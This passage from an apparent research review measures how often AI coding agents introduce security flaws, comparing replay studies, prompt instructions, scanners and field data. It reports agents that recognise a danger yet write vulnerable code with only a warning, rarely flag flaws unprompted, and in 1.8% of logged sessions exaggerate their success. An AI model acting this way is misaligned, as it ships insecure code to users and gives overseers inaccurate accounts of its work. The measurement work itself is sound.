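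As in Kabanov's study, agents sometimes recognized the danger but wrote the vulnerable code anyway. They did this in 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw (20.7%), often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw.

### Why the replay rates are not base rates

Deng and colleagues replayed only tasks that had already gone wrong. Suppose an agent works on 1,000 tasks. In 900 of them it never introduces a flaw, and in each of the other 100 it has a 26% chance of doing so. It will introduce a flaw in about 26 tasks, or 2.6% of the total. But if researchers replay only those 26 tasks, the flaw will return in about 26% of the runs, ten times the rate for all tasks.

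The same example shows why the fall from 100% in the original projects to about 26% in the replay is not evidence of progress. Replaying the tasks with the same agent would produce a similar fall.

The true rate of insecure new code may also be higher, because each run counted only the original flaw or a similar one. The comparisons between configurations are more useful than the rates themselves, though the researchers judged only whether the flaw returned, not whether the new code worked.

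### Copying from existing code

The replay kept the surrounding project the same for all eight configurations. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) instead kept the task the same and varied the security of the surrounding code.

In the researchers' first setting, agents wrote a new web backend for each of 96 tasks. The project folder contained up to five finished applications that the new backend did not need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each application, and also ran every task without any existing applications. They then tested whether each new backend worked and withstood attacks.

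In the second setting, agents wrote a missing piece of code in one of five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was insecure. A solution passed if the project could be built and a known attack on the agent's code failed.

| | New backends | C and C++ projects |
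|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 3 | 5 |
| Insecure code nearby, compared with none | 3.4 points worse | Not measured |
| Secure code nearby, compared with none | 4.4 points better | Not measured |
| Average gap between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
| Largest gap for one agent | 12.5 points | 49.0 points |

One C task came from OpenSC, a program for smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds a file path. In one version of the task, a similar function in another file contained a check that keeps the program within the memory reserved for the path. In the other version, that check was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol read the similar function both times and included the check in its own code only when that function had it.

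The gap is probably larger in the C projects because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. The choice of tasks also matters, because Sun and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities with similar code elsewhere in the project. An automatic search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidates, so the 35.4-point gap applies when there is similar code to copy, which many changes do not have. The C tasks had no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from insecure examples making the agents' code worse and how much from secure examples making it better.

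Insecure applications had little effect when their weaknesses could not occur in the new backend. This suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than writing less secure code in general because the project was badly written.

Telling agents to follow the project's style, which is common in real work, widened the gap in the C projects to 39–55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. In the backend tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so it seems to have made the agents copy less from neighbouring code, whether or not it was secure.

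The researchers then questioned three of the agents about vulnerable C code they had just written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project, which had a similar flaw. Such explanations are not always reliable, but this one is consistent with the measured effect of the surrounding code.

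The agents rarely raised the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents in none. The 69.9% is also an incomplete measure of how well agents review code. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so an agent that reported bugs in everything would score well.

Secure code in a project can help only if the agent reads it. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) reports that agents looked at the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, because they mostly searched for how to make the feature work. When they did look at it, they produced secure code more often.

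### Security instructions in the prompt

The evidence on short security reminders is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' study, one sentence about following best practices substantially improved the backends of all three agents. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect from a similar reminder. They tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on short Python tasks, with all three running the open model Qwen3.6. They counted how often the code worked but contained the flaw the task was designed to test for.

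| Guidance in the prompt | Runs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that type of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions on what this particular code must check | 6.9% |

Only the last two reductions were large enough to rule out chance. The last kind of guidance is hard to use because somebody has to know about the flaw before the agent writes the code. Sun and colleagues used stronger models, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The tasks may also matter, because a short function often needs one specific check, while a general reminder can improve many separate decisions in a whole application.

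The agents in Guo and colleagues' study did not learn from their mistakes either. They repaired 85.7% of the flaws when shown the failing security test, but in a new session they introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, about as often as agents that had never seen the failure. The researchers' system rewrites the security principles after each failure and keeps a change only if tests show it helps. It cut the rate to 11.5%. In a separate test on unfamiliar tasks, the agents produced working code at least as often as before.

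In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used models' failures to improve their instructions. They first collected ordinary-sounding requests that led models to write vulnerable Python code. The models' code had a security finding 23% of the time, even when they were told to write secure code and told which weaknesses to avoid. The researchers then generated thousands of variations of these requests and had a program repeatedly rewrite the model's standing instructions based on findings from the scanner Semgrep. The final instructions reduced vulnerable answers by up to 48%, with little change in how often the code passed its tests. Preparing them cost about $150 per model.

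To test the instructions on ordinary work, Einstein and colleagues took 203 Python tasks, none chosen for its security risks, from the sessions that Baumann and colleagues had logged. The original work had added at least one new finding in 22 of them (11%). The new instructions raised the share of answers that passed their tests and had no finding by up to 13.5%. However, the researchers had condensed each conversation into a single request, and the models answered once, without tools. Semgrep both guided the rewriting and judged the results, so the gain covers only flaws it can detect. In the main test, the instructions did not reduce missing login checks, perhaps because those depend on the design of a whole application.

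In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each built 100 whole web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The added paragraph cut the average number of findings per application by about a third, from 20 to 13.5. Many of the findings it prevented were simple omissions, such as missing security settings in the site's responses, but serious findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

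The same paragraph raised the number of packages the agents added from about three per application to more than six. Serious security advisories for those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages were unnecessary. Of 38 applications that had no users or accounts, 36 included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without the paragraph.

Three packages accounted for all the serious advisories that came only with the added packages. Their problems were in tools for building the packages, so they may not affect the running site. Twelve applications used alternatives that did the same job, and none of these had a serious advisory. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might therefore avoid most of the side effect, though Andročec did not test this. The paragraph also slowed Claude Code from a median of three minutes per application to almost six.

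Security instructions can also make agents worse at the task. When Zhao and colleagues told agents which type of weakness to avoid in their 186 feature requests, the code became more secure, but the share of working solutions fell by about seven percentage points, which cancelled out the benefit. Their agents used models from 2025. Newer models may do better, since Guo and colleagues saw little loss of working code from their more specific guidance.

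### Checking and repairing the code

Another approach is to check the finished code and send any problems back to the agent. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write code for 26 security-related prompts and a language model review each answer. Scanner findings fell by 42% after repairs based on this review, and by 57% when the models also received the scanners' original reports. However, 15–22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, and Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked.

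The drop in findings may overstate the real improvement, because the scanners that guided the second set of repairs also measured the result. *A.S.E 2.0* compared the results of a static analysis scanner with those of working attacks on nearly 29,000 pieces of functioning code. The scanner missed 40% of the pieces that an attack could break and flagged 27% of the pieces that withstood attack.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini write short programs and revise them over five rounds, with feedback from one of four kinds of checker. They compared each checker's verdict on the programs with the results of hidden tests of function and security.

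| Source of the feedback | Improvement according to the checker | Improvement in the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the code | 16.0 points | None |
| A language model writes attacks and predicts the correct results | 11.8 points | 1.7 points worse |
| The scanner CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A program runs attacks and examines what happens | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |

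A user who relied on the language model's review would have thought the programs were steadily improving when they were not. This may help explain why asking the agent to review its changes did so little in the replay experiment. CodeQL produced a smaller but real gain, and only the method that ran attacks and checked the results produced a large one.

Scanning code at commit time works best if the first draft is already good. Einstein and colleagues had models rewrite their code up to 36 times, stopping when Semgrep found no problems. A few attempts with the improved instructions left fewer flawed programs than 30 attempts with ordinary prompts.

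Even running attacks helped much less in large projects. When Le and colleagues added their method to three coding agents working on Zhao and colleagues' feature requests, the share of solutions that passed the security tests rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, it rose from 20% to 25%. The agents also produced slightly more working code, but about three-quarters or more of the solutions still failed the security tests.

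## How far controlled rates predict rates in real use

Researchers have measured the four mistakes at different points between a model's first answer and a live website. The first three rows of this table are controlled tests, and the rest are field studies.

| Study | Rate | Unit | Stage | Detector | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | About 72% vulnerable | Claude Fable 5's working solutions to tasks with a trap | Generated | Security tests | October 2026 |
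| Veracode | 38% with the flaw | Answers to short tasks with a trap | Generated | Static analysis | October 2026 |
| Churilov | 2.2–3.4% with an invented package | Answers | Generated | Registry lookup | April 2026 |
| GitGuardian | 3.2%, probably secrets per 100 commits | Marked Claude Code commits | Committed | Secret scanner | 2025 |
| Singla and colleagues | 2.5% with a known flaw | Packages that agents added or updated | Pull request | Public vulnerability records | Up to November 2025 |
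| Liu and colleagues | 1.7% with a new finding | Marked commits | Committed | Semgrep | Up to March 2026 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 0.47 new findings | 1,000 vibe-coded lines | Committed | Semgrep | Up to September 2026 |
| Deng and colleagues | 91% with an exploitable flaw, 64% with broken access control | Live applications | Deployed | AI auditors and two researchers | 2026 |

The test rates for vulnerable code are far above the rate per commit but below the rate per application, so no single correction turns one into the other. A test rate would predict a field rate only if five things were true:

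1. The test tasks resemble the work that people give to agents.
2. The code that an agent writes is the code that people ship.
3. The test uses the same models and harnesses as people do.
4. The test and the field study count the same things as flaws.
5. Researchers can recognize AI-written code in the field.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

The best agent in Wu and colleagues' test produced working and secure code in 25.1% of tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best pairing of agent and model succeeded on 23.8% of 105 tasks in *SecureVibeBench*. Both sets consist of tasks built around real vulnerabilities, so the similarity of the two figures does not make either a better guide to ordinary work.

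Other choices of task produce very different rates. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites two studies of older models. One found that at least 62% of 331,000 C programs were vulnerable, and the other found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4. The PHP rate is far below the 91% that Deng and colleagues found in live applications in 2026, so controlled tests do not always give higher rates than real use.

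People often ask agents to do things other than write new code. Baumann and colleagues classified only 12.1% of prompts as mainly requests for new code. More prompts (18.2%) asked the agent to explain existing code, and similar shares asked for help with version control (12.6%) and debugging (12.1%).

Predicting real-use rates from controlled ones requires knowing what share of ordinary tasks contain a trap, which nobody has measured. If agents fail 72% of the time when there is a trap and never otherwise, and Semgrep catches every flaw, then Liu and colleagues' 1.7% implies that about 2.4% of commits involve a trap. If Semgrep catches only half of the flaws, that share rises to 4.7%.

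The tests are more relevant to whole applications. Even an ordinary website with accounts and a database needs logins, queries and access rules, so whoever builds it will have several chances to make a security mistake.

Sun and colleagues found that agents copy patterns from the surrounding code, so the same task can also produce different rates of security mistakes in different projects. A realistic test would therefore have to match the quality of people's existing code as well as their requests.

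### Generated code and shipped code

Most tests judge an agent's response to a single request, but real users keep giving the agent instructions. Tang and colleagues report a median of five user messages per session for Claude Code and three for Cursor. Users also discard much of the code that agents write. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59.4% of the code reached a commit. That share is probably too high for agents in general, because the dataset omits sessions in which the user abandoned all the output. Discarded code rarely comes back in another form. Of 100 deletions that the researchers checked by hand, 92 did not reappear in the commit.

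Review and maintenance change the code further. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code underwent further changes, including bug fixes. Many projects also never go live. Deng and colleagues found a working public version of only 11% of the vibe-coded web applications they collected.

These filters reduce the number of flaws that reach the public, but they lower the rate per line only if people discard vulnerable code more readily than safe code. If users threw away 40% of the lines at random, about 40% of the flaws would go too, and the rate would stay the same. Nobody seems to have measured whether users discard vulnerable code more readily, but many flaws still reach live applications.

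### Models and harnesses

Field studies usually lag behind model releases. For example, Liu and colleagues' data end in March 2026, while Wu and colleagues tested models that came out later. Field data also often omit the model's name. Tang and colleagues could not compare models because one of their two datasets does not record which model was used, and in the other, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they annotated.

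Researchers often test a model in its standard harness with default settings, as Sun and colleagues did, but real users add to the harness. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 28% of Claude Code sessions used a skill, and in 48% the agent delegated work to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the job. Such additions can have a large effect. In Deng and colleagues' replay, a single security skill more than halved the rate at which flaws returned.

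Agents in a code editor also tend to fail in different ways from agents on the command line. Tang and colleagues found faulty code in 22.9% of editor episodes and 8.5% of command-line episodes, whereas violated instructions were more common on the command line (49.5% versus 32.3%). Differences in users and tasks may explain part of this.

An older field rate could still be roughly right for newer models if people use them in the same way, because the strongest model in the replay did no better than the middle one, and Veracode's best scores hardly moved in a year. The rate may be too low for people who choose a cheaper model, because the weakest model in the replay did clearly worse.

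No published study appears to have measured the same model on the same work in both controlled tests and real use, which would be the most direct check. Deng and colleagues replayed real flaws, but with GPT-5.6 models instead of the agents that had written the original code. Einstein and colleagues took 203 tasks from logged sessions but reduced each conversation to one request. Baumann and colleagues report that a newer benchmark, SWE-Together, turns their sessions into multi-turn tasks with a simulated user. Researchers could give such tasks to the model that did the original work, then scan both versions of the code with the same tool.

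### What scanners get wrong

Wu and colleagues attacked the finished code, while most field studies of commits rely on static analysis. To see how much this difference matters in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared the results of two scanners with human checks of 1,080 pieces of code by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The human checks looked for the one weakness that each task targeted.

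| | People | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code judged secure | 61% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | – | 52% | 67% |
| Share of vulnerable code detected | – | 54% | 34% |

Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable pieces of code and raised about as many false alarms as it had misses, so its total was almost exactly right by luck. A scanner can therefore give the right overall rate while being wrong about many individual pieces of code.

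We cannot use these error rates to correct the field studies. Semgrep flagged roughly 30% of the secure pieces of code in this test. If it flagged ordinary commits at the same rate, Liu and colleagues would have found security issues in about 30% of them instead of 1.7%. False alarms are much more common in the test because every task involves code that is easy to get wrong.

A newer study, *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026), looked for flaws in code that had passed the scan. It started with 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, found nothing in 654 of them. A language model then looked for possible flaws in those 654, and an agent wrote and ran attacks. The attacks fully or partly confirmed a flaw in 95 of the 654 samples (14.5%). Both scanners lacked rules to catch some common problems, such as weak random numbers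 and weak protection of stored passwords.

The datasets consist of security-sensitive or deliberately vulnerable code, so the 14.5% is not the share of clean commits that contain a flaw. The figure could be too low even for these samples, because the agent attacked only the flaws that the language model had suspected.

Scanners do better when their rules fit the task. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for particular test scenarios. The researchers checked 40 results by hand and disagreed with the scanner on only three. But researchers can't write such rules for every project in a field study, and some flaws leave nothing to search for. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that this is often true of missing input checks, missing access checks and missing salts (random data added to passwords before storage).

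### Unmarked AI code

Field researchers mostly rely on attribution markers to identify agents' work, and how much they find depends on where they look. In data up to October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Counting pull requests instead of commits would have missed 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits.

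Horikawa and colleagues report that the default setting for naming Copilot as a co-author in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, changed in three consecutive releases. An apparent rise or fall in Copilot's activity could reflect only a change in this setting.

Some communities hardly use AI markers. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 student commits from three years of a prototyping course and found no AI co-author lines, although some students mentioned AI in ordinary text. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that the median quantum computing project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of its pull requests in 2026, compared with 4.56% for the median mainstream scientific project. All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do, so the gap may reflect project rules more than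 actual use. Most disclosures can also come from one person, as in one project where a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

Researchers have tried to recognize unmarked code by its style. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, hid the markers and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. When given one commit of each kind, the best program ranked the agent's as more likely to be AI-written about 86% of the time. But marked agent commits made up only 5.9% of the test, so only a third of the commits the program flagged had carried an agent's marker, and the rest came from the much larger human group.

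The program may be better than it looks, because some of the other two-thirds may be unmarked agent commits. But it relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, which users can easily alter. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, one type of detector recognized Claude Code's commits hardly better than chance.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates the share of Python functions written by AI without using markers. It uses a classifier trained on AI-written functions and on human-written functions from 2018, before capable models existed. The classifier can detect AI-written code that nobody disclosed, but it may become less accurate as models change.

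There is still no reliable estimate of how much AI code is unmarked. In one dataset, *AgenTag* (2026) found an explicit sign of AI authorship in at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human. That count excludes agents that left no sign.

Unmarked agent code that is counted as human can shrink the measured difference between agents and people. Suppose that agents introduce two flaws per 1,000 lines and people one, and that agents wrote 30% of the code counted as human. The human group would then have 1.3 flaws per 1,000 lines, and the measured ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 2. Xia and Miller found a ratio of 1.14. If agents wrote 30% of the code counted as human in that comparison, the true ratio would be about 1.2, and even at 50% it would be only about 1.3. These estimates assume that marked and unmarked agent code are equally flawed.

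Errors in the human group do not affect the rate for marked agent code. That rate could still be a poor guide to agents in general if people who leave the marker on are more or less careful than those who remove it.

### From lines to commits and applications

Much of the gap between the 1.7% of commits and the 91% of applications with at least one flaw arises because applications are larger than commits. If flaws were spread evenly at 0.47 per 1,000 lines, the share of changes or applications with at least one flaw would be 1 − e^(−0.47 × lines ÷ 1,000).

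| Size | Expected share with at least one flaw | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-line change | About 2% | 1.7% of marked commits |
| 1,000-line change | About 37% | No comparable figure |
| 8,254-line application | About 98% | 91% of live applications |

Fifty lines is a reasonable size for a commit, since the median in Horikawa and colleagues' data was 60 changed lines for Claude Code and 26 for Copilot. The application size is the median in Deng and colleagues' full collection.

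Deng and colleagues confirmed 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines, close to Baumann and colleagues' 0.47, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two studies used different detectors and counted different things. Broken access control, which Semgrep rarely detects, made up 28.6% of Deng and colleagues' flaws. Two rules, one for version labels in GitHub Actions and one for unchecked file paths, produced 46% of the Semgrep findings in Baumann and colleagues' sessions, and many of the findings from these rules may be impossible to exploit.

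Flaws in real code also cluster in a small share of commits. Liu and colleagues' 22,687 findings fell in 1.7% of the 302,579 commits, an average of more than four per affected commit. If the findings had been scattered at random, about 7.2% of commits would have contained at least one. Long commits explain some of this clustering, as does repetition of the same mistake within a commit.

Flaws cluster similarly in the applications. Deng and colleagues found an average of 2.1 flaws in applications of up to 5,000 lines and 12.4 in those of more than 20,000. Of the 200 applications, 18 had no flaws, whereas only about three would have had none if flaws had been spread at random within each size group.

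Larger applications had fewer flaws per line, with 0.22 per 1,000 lines in the largest group and 0.85 in the smallest. Multiplying a rate per line by a project's size can therefore give a badly wrong estimate. A 50,000-line application would have about 42 flaws at the higher rate but 11 at the lower one.

The 0.47 figure is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. As in the April version, vibe-coded commits contributed no more than about 6% of the lines, so a few unusual projects could change the figure substantially. If the remaining lines include generated files or copied libraries, the human rate may also be too low.

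### Absolute rates and comparisons with people

The rate at which agents make security mistakes is useful for deciding how much checking a team's code needs. How that rate compares with people's matters more for deciding who should write the code. Agents that make mistakes at the same rate as people will still produce more flaws in total if they write more code.

| Mistake | Comparison with people | Main weakness |
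|---|---|---|
| Committed secrets | Claude Code's rate per commit was 2.4 times the human rate in August 2025 and about equal in December | Different users and projects, and longer commits |
| Invented packages | None | – |
| Package versions with known flaws | 2.46% for agents and 1.64% for people, but agents have fewer per pull request | Different kinds of updates |
| Broken access control in applications | None | – |
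| Over-broad cloud permissions | 9.5% of openly agent-made pull requests and 9.8% of people's broadened permissions | Many of these changes may be necessary |
| Other vulnerable code | 3.8 times as many findings per line for vibe coding, 1.14 times for agents' commits in shared projects, and no clear difference per line in older pull requests | Different tasks, and unmarked agent code in two of the three |

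The comparison is best for other vulnerable code, especially in the logged sessions, where unmarked code is less of a problem. But no study has randomly assigned real tasks to agents and people.

A useful human baseline for broken access control would come from applications that people wrote without agents and that are similar in size and purpose to the agent-written ones. The same auditors would have to examine both groups without knowing which was which. Choosing human-written applications from before 2022 would avoid unmarked AI code, but those applications would also use older software, and their developers would have had more time to fix flaws.

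Using the same scanner on human and AI code can still produce an unfair ratio. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applies identical Semgrep rules to human-written and AI-generated functions in three languages. Any general tendency to raise false alarms would affect both groups, but the ratio would still be wrong if, for example, people tended to write safety checks in a form the scanner did not recognize.

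### What agent makers could measure

The companies that make coding agents could answer many of these questions more easily. They know which version of the model and harness handled each request, and the code passes through their systems even if the commit has no marker. They could count how often agents try to install packages that do not exist, or check whether a leaked key came from the user or the agent. They could also test a new security check on a random half of sessions, which would separate its effect from differences between users and tasks.

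No maker of coding agents appears to have published a rate of security mistakes from its own usage data. Their published studies cover other aspects of use. For example, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), by Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how long agents work without interruption and how often they stop to ask questions. Baumann and colleagues found turns of similar length in their own sessions, but Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification much less often than Anthropic had reported, in about 3% of turns. Such differences show why outside data is also useful, since a company's users or definitions may differ from those in public projects.

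This kind of measurement is possible with public logs. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, searched their sessions for agents that exaggerated their success and found such exaggeration in 1.8% of the sessions. A company could search for risky install commands or loosened access rules in the same way, and publish only the totals to protect its customers' privacy.

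A company whose agent runs on a customer's computer may not know from session data whether the code went live, who repaired it later or whether anyone attacked it. Platforms that also publish their customers' applications could check more of this. Lovable, for example, could report how many applications fail its security scan, how many go live anyway and how many of the warnings are correct.
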